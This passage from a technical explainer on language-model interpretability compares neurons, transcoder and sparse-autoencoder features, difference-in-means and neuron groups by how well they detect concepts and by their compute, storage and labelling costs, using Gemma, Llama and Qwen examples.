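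The researchers plotted the average activity of each transcoder feature and each neuron against the position in the line. Of the eight features in layer 20 with the cleanest peaks, seven had a neuron with a similar curve, and most of those seven also matched in their weights. The eighth had no neuron with similar weights. Across all layers, only 27 of the 142 features with some kind of peak (19%) were neuron features. The researchers consider their criterion for a peak too loose, but the difference shows how much the share of neuron features depends on which features one examines. Removing neurons in these layers only slightly reduced the model's accuracy at predicting line breaks, so the causal evidence is also modest.

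The other case is the addition study, in which removing transcoder features related to 28 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy to 30.6%. The researchers chose these features with the rule that *Arithmetic in the Wild* used for neurons. In the widest published transcoder, the rule selected 87 features, 63 of which had decoders closely aligned with one of the neurons. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy to 23.6%, and removing all 87 features did nearly as much damage.

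The other 24 features seem to carry some of the signal as a backup. Removing only those 24 had almost no effect, so the researchers describe them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the 63 aligned features left accuracy at 75.2%, while removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%, which suggests that the 24 are more than artefacts.

### A cleaner unit for "red"

Single neurons are usually enough to detect a common concept. On 113 labelled tasks, the best neuron had a higher average AUC than the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested (0.854 against 0.832 on Gemma 3 4B). Transcoder features consistently did better only on two-word phrases, each of which is rare. The earlier example of translating the Russian word for "red" suggests how a transcoder can represent something more specific than any neuron does.

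Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word. Neuron 5039 responds to "red", but also to "transparent", "visibility" and "redirect". Neuron 7405 responds to words for colours in general, and neuron 10102 responds to words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". Together they identify the colour red, because nothing else fits all three.

One of the researchers' TopK transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The decoder of one was approximately

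0.68·n₅₀₃₉ + 0.38·n₇₄₀₅ + 0.15·n₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09·n₄₁₃₇

where each n is a neuron's output direction. Neuron 10100 responds to word fragments such as "rid" and "rip", and neuron 4137 to the letter R. The combination had a similarity of 0.85 to the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. When the researchers mapped the passages that activate neuron 5039 most, this feature covered one distinct group of them, and a different feature covered passages about transparency in the sense of openness.

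This is the kind of polysemanticity that transcoders should resolve, and it involves only a few neurons, not the very many that Dunefsky and colleagues had in mind. But the result depends on the transcoder. Google's Gemma Scope transcoder used only neuron features for the same prompt, and one of them mixed "red" with "transparent", just as neuron 5039 does. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the case as preliminary and are unsure whether the model uses a separate representation of "red".

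Some evidence suggests that such combinations are common. In several transcoders for this layer, when a feature was active, the neuron with the closest weights was among the 128 most active neurons about 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was active about 75% of the time. These figures are averages over all features, including neuron features, so they don't show what the rates would be for the unmatched features alone.

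### Mixture-of-experts models and cross-layer transcoders

All 13 transcoders are for dense models with at most 27 billion parameters, but most leading open models use mixture-of-experts layers. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 neuron directions, slightly more than the number of features in a typical transcoder. A perfect transcoder of that size could copy the neurons, so there would be little point in training it.

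Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one layer of this model, and it represented only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% with neuron initialisation. They recommend against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the MLP has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

Imperfect copying seems to be a general problem with this kind of training. A new gated MLP trained to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B recovered 72.6% of the layer's neurons when it had the same number of neurons as the layer. An MLP with a quarter as many recovered 6.3%, mostly those with the strongest activations. A neuron without a matching feature may therefore be important to the model but too weakly active for the training to recover.

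Unlike features in ordinary transcoders, a feature in a *cross-layer transcoder* can add to the outputs of several later layers. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the features that wrote more to later layers had encoders less like those of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as tentative evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's own computation. But these features could also be correct summaries of chains of neurons across several layers. Each neuron writes only to its own layer, so such a feature would also look unlike each neuron in the chain. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the model's activations and checking whether the cross-layer transcoder predicts the effects, which the study did not do.

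## What each method costs, and the methods in between

If many transcoder features are copies of neurons, it matters how much work it takes to make the copies. A method can require a lot of computation, labelled data or time spent reading examples, and it can also add its own errors.

### Computation and storage

A neuron search needs one forward pass for each labelled example and one score for each pair of a neuron and a concept. Knauer and colleagues had 4,608 coordinates and 660 codes for each of their four tasks, or about 3 million scores per task. Activations for all 88,287 visits in their test set would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. With 1,000 shuffles, the permutation test would require about 3 billion more scores per task, but no more forward passes.

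Dictionaries need far more data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training one SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), 30 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B took 17 hours on two GPUs, or just over one GPU-hour each, with a third as many tokens. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 352 GPU-hours for an SAE on one layer of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. These runs used different GPUs, dictionary sizes and amounts of text, so the figures give only a rough range.

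Tracing circuits requires a dictionary for every layer. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for three Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, equivalent to running one H100 at 40% of its top speed for about five years.

The activations for *Gemma Scope* also filled about 20 pebibytes of disk space. Gemma 2 9B represents each token as 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each, so 8 billion tokens take about 100 tebibytes for one location in one layer. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), the activations of Llama-3.1-8B take up 4,096 times as much space as the text, and its researchers generated them during training instead of storing them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much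 as generating them again.

The next suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), was larger still. It involved about 110 petabytes of data and over a trillion trained parameters, more than 20 times the combined total of the five Gemma 3 models it covers. Dictionaries that span several layers need especially large amounts of computation and parameters, because their decoders connect every pair of layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues report that the computation would naively grow with the square of the number of layers. They reduced this to roughly linear growth by skipping inactive features, but the number of parameters still grows with the square.

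Most researchers never do this computation, because they can download the results. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, provides free SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models. But each dictionary is made for one model. Arora and colleagues point out that using dictionaries to follow a model through training takes extra computation, whereas a neuron search only needs new forward passes at each checkpoint. Adapting an old dictionary can reduce this extra computation. McDougall and colleagues adapted the dictionaries they had trained on the base Gemma 3 models for the chat versions.

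### Errors that the method adds

A neuron search uses the network's own activations, so it has no reconstruction error. Keeping only the strongest neurons introduces error, so Shabalin and Piotrowski had to train a linear map to correct the pruned output.

Dictionaries always leave something out. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, two Gemma Scope transcoders failed to reproduce 11% and 16% of the variance, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's own two standard transcoders failed to reproduce 17% and 20%. A smaller error doesn't guarantee a smaller change in the model's predictions. The Gemma Scope transcoder with the 16% error changed the predictions about six times as much, measured by KL divergence, as the standard one with the 17% error, though the researchers measured the two errors against different targets.

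Lieberum and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions harm a model's predictions more when they replace the residual stream than when they replace the output of one MLP or attention block, probably because a single block adds only a small part of the stream.

### Automatic descriptions

Once a researcher has a set of units, a person or a program has to work out what each one means. The raters in the SoLU study spent one or two minutes on each neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, or 918,000 units if each sign counts separately. At 90 seconds per unit, one person would need about 23,000 hours, or over 11 years of full-time work.

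In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each neuron and then predict its activations from the explanation, as Bricken and colleagues later did with Claude. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce refined this in 2024. Their system writes 20 descriptions for each neuron and picks the best one using a simulator, a language model fine-tuned to predict activations from a description. So a method based on neurons can depend on another trained model even if it needs no dictionary. For example, Arora and colleagues find their circuits without a second model but use automatic descriptions to label the neurons.

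Picking the best of 20 descriptions also inflates the winner's score, because the choice depends partly on luck. If 20 equally good descriptions have a true score of 0.5 and their measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner will typically score about 0.59. Scoring the winner again on new passages avoids this bias.

Describing a whole model is now affordable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated an automatic interpretation test five times on each of four SAEs. The calls to OpenAI's models cost about $30 in total, or $1.50 per run. If each run covered 1,000 features, one feature cost 0.15 cents. At that rate, one description for each of Llama's 918,000 units would cost about $1,400. Twenty candidate descriptions per unit would cost up to $28,000, though running a small simulator on one's own hardware could be cheaper.

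### Difference in means

Unlike a neuron search or a sparse probe, *difference-in-means* can use any direction in a layer, and finding it takes one subtraction:

d = (average activation vector with the concept) − (average activation vector without it)

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then d is (2, 0), which lies along the first neuron's axis. If they are (2, 2) and (1, 1), then d is (1, 1), and the concept is spread equally over both neurons. Projecting a new activation vector onto d shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of d to the activations steers the model towards the concept.

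The method has no weights to train, but the direction it finds reflects every difference between the two sets of examples. For example, if most of the sentences about dogs are set outdoors, the dog direction will also partly represent being outdoors.

The AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared simple methods like this with SAEs on Gemma 2 models. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, and writing an instruction in the prompt was the best way to steer the model. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Together with the results from Kantamneni and colleagues, this is evidence against training an SAE to detect a concept that people can already label. AxBench adds evidence against using SAEs for steering, but it doesn't count against using them to find concepts that nobody has thought of.

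### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for neurons that tend to be active together, which needs neither concept labels nor a large dictionary. They record a layer's neurons on many tokens, put the activations in a matrix A with one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY, where Y has no negative entries

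Each column of Z is a group of neurons with their weights, and each column of Y shows how much each group contributes to one token's activations. Suppose three neurons have the activations (2, 1, 0) on "Monday" and (2, 0, 1) on "Tuesday". One solution has a shared group, (2, 0, 0), and two specific ones, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The activations on "Monday" are then the sum of the first and second groups, and those on "Tuesday" are the sum of the first and third.

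The algorithm improves Z and Y in turn and keeps only the largest weights in each group. Y records which tokens use each group, so finding examples that activate a group doesn't require a separate search.

Shafran and colleagues compared 100 such groups per layer with published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and with small SAEs they trained on the same data with the same number of features. GPT-4o-mini described each unit, and the researchers generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the unit's average response to the fitting sentences to its average response to the neutral ones, so 0 means no difference and 0.69 means twice the response. The groups did about as well as the published SAEs or better, and outperformed the small ones. Over 75% of the groups scored above 0, which is modest because about half would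 do so by chance.

The steering results favour the groups more clearly. The researchers amplified each unit while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The groups beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though that method uses labels.

But the effects were weak. In the Llama layers for which Shafran and colleagues published averages, the combined score for concept and fluency never exceeded 0.5 out of 2, even after choosing the best of 14 settings for each unit. The comparison may also favour broad concepts, because 100 groups have to cover the main patterns in the data, whereas the 100 SAE features were a random sample from a much larger dictionary.

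In an experiment on GPT-2 Large, the groups of neurons for the seven days of the week shared a core. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Saturday raised the logit of "Saturday" by 2.4 and lowered those of every other day except Sunday. A search for a Monday neuron could therefore return a core neuron that responds to any day of the week, and a low selectivity score would not show that the model combines this neuron with more specific ones.

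A still simpler method can separate the meanings of one polysemantic neuron. For each of 50 random neurons from Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the passages that activate the neuron into 16 clusters, based on the activations of the layer's other neurons. A language model then matched further passages to the right cluster 93% of the time. It did about as well with clusters from the researchers' own transcoders (92% to 94%) and worse with clusters from Gemma Scope's transcoders (79% and 87%). Someone who needs to understand a few neurons may therefore not need a dictionary to separate their meanings.

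Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder in which every feature belongs to a known neuron. Each neuron gets 16 features, which can be active only when that neuron is among the most active in the layer. This raised the unexplained variance from 19.5% to 22.1% but slightly reduced the change in the model's predictions. The method still requires a full training run.

### A budget for one labelled concept

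Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3.1 8B has a neuron for insults. She collects 2,000 labelled passages to choose a neuron and another 3,000, half of them insulting, to test it. By the formula of Yan and colleagues, 3,000 balanced passages are enough to measure the chosen neuron's AUC to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Without a separate test set, she would need about 13,000 passages, because the same guarantee would have to hold for all 459,000 neurons at once.

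At 200 tokens per passage, the search and the test use a million tokens, which an H100 can process in about a minute. The researcher also runs the model on 10 million tokens of ordinary text, which takes perhaps another ten minutes. She then draws 100 passages from that text, across the winning neuron's whole range of activation, and reads them in about half an hour. This lets her estimate how often the neuron's activations involve insults, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

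Labelling the passages by hand takes far longer, about 14 hours for 5,000 passages at 10 seconds each. If the labels already exist, as they did for the hospital visits, reading takes the most time. A language model could also write or label the passages, but the search would then look for whatever that model writes or labels as an insult, so a person should check a sample.

Difference-in-means and a sparse probe can reuse the same passages and activations with almost no extra compute. They can show that the model represents insults across many neurons even if no single neuron does. Trying a downloaded dictionary also takes little compute, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for the test. Training new SAEs for all 32 layers, at 12 GPU-hours each, would add 384 GPU-hours, and even more training wouldn't guarantee a feature that represents insults.

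### A budget for an inventory

A different researcher might want a list of the concepts that Gemma 3 4B represents, without knowing in advance what they are. Neuron searches, probes and difference-in-means can't produce this list, because each starts from a labelled concept.

The remaining task is to describe the units that no one has matched to labels. The table compares the cost of doing this for three kinds of units across the model's 34 layers, at 0.15 cents per description.

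| | Neurons, one unit per sign | Transcoder features, 262,144 per layer | Neuron groups, 400 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 696,000 | 8.9 million | 13,600 |
| Training | None | None if downloaded; otherwise perhaps 30 to 400 GPU-hours | A short fit for each layer |
| One description each | $1,000 | $13,000 | $20 |
| Main weakness | Many units mix several concepts | Many features may depend on the training run | Too few units for rare concepts |

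The lower training figure comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who trained five sets of transcoders for all layers of this model in about 140 GPU-hours. The upper figure assumes 12 hours per layer, and very wide dictionaries could take longer. With a downloaded suite of dictionaries, describing the features is the largest expense. Features that are never active need no description, which would lower that expense.

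Nobody can check millions of descriptions by hand, but a random sample of 240 is enough to estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, what share are accurate. Checking the sample takes six hours at 90 seconds per description.

Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer and did not establish whether their method works with thousands. Neurons are the cheapest way to get a large list of concepts, but a description based on a neuron's strongest activations will often miss its other meanings. With transcoders, the list can include rarer concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, but each reliable entry costs more. Describing the million features of Shabalin and Piotrowski's widest TopK transcoder would cost about $1,500 for one layer, and most of those features did not recur in a second training run.
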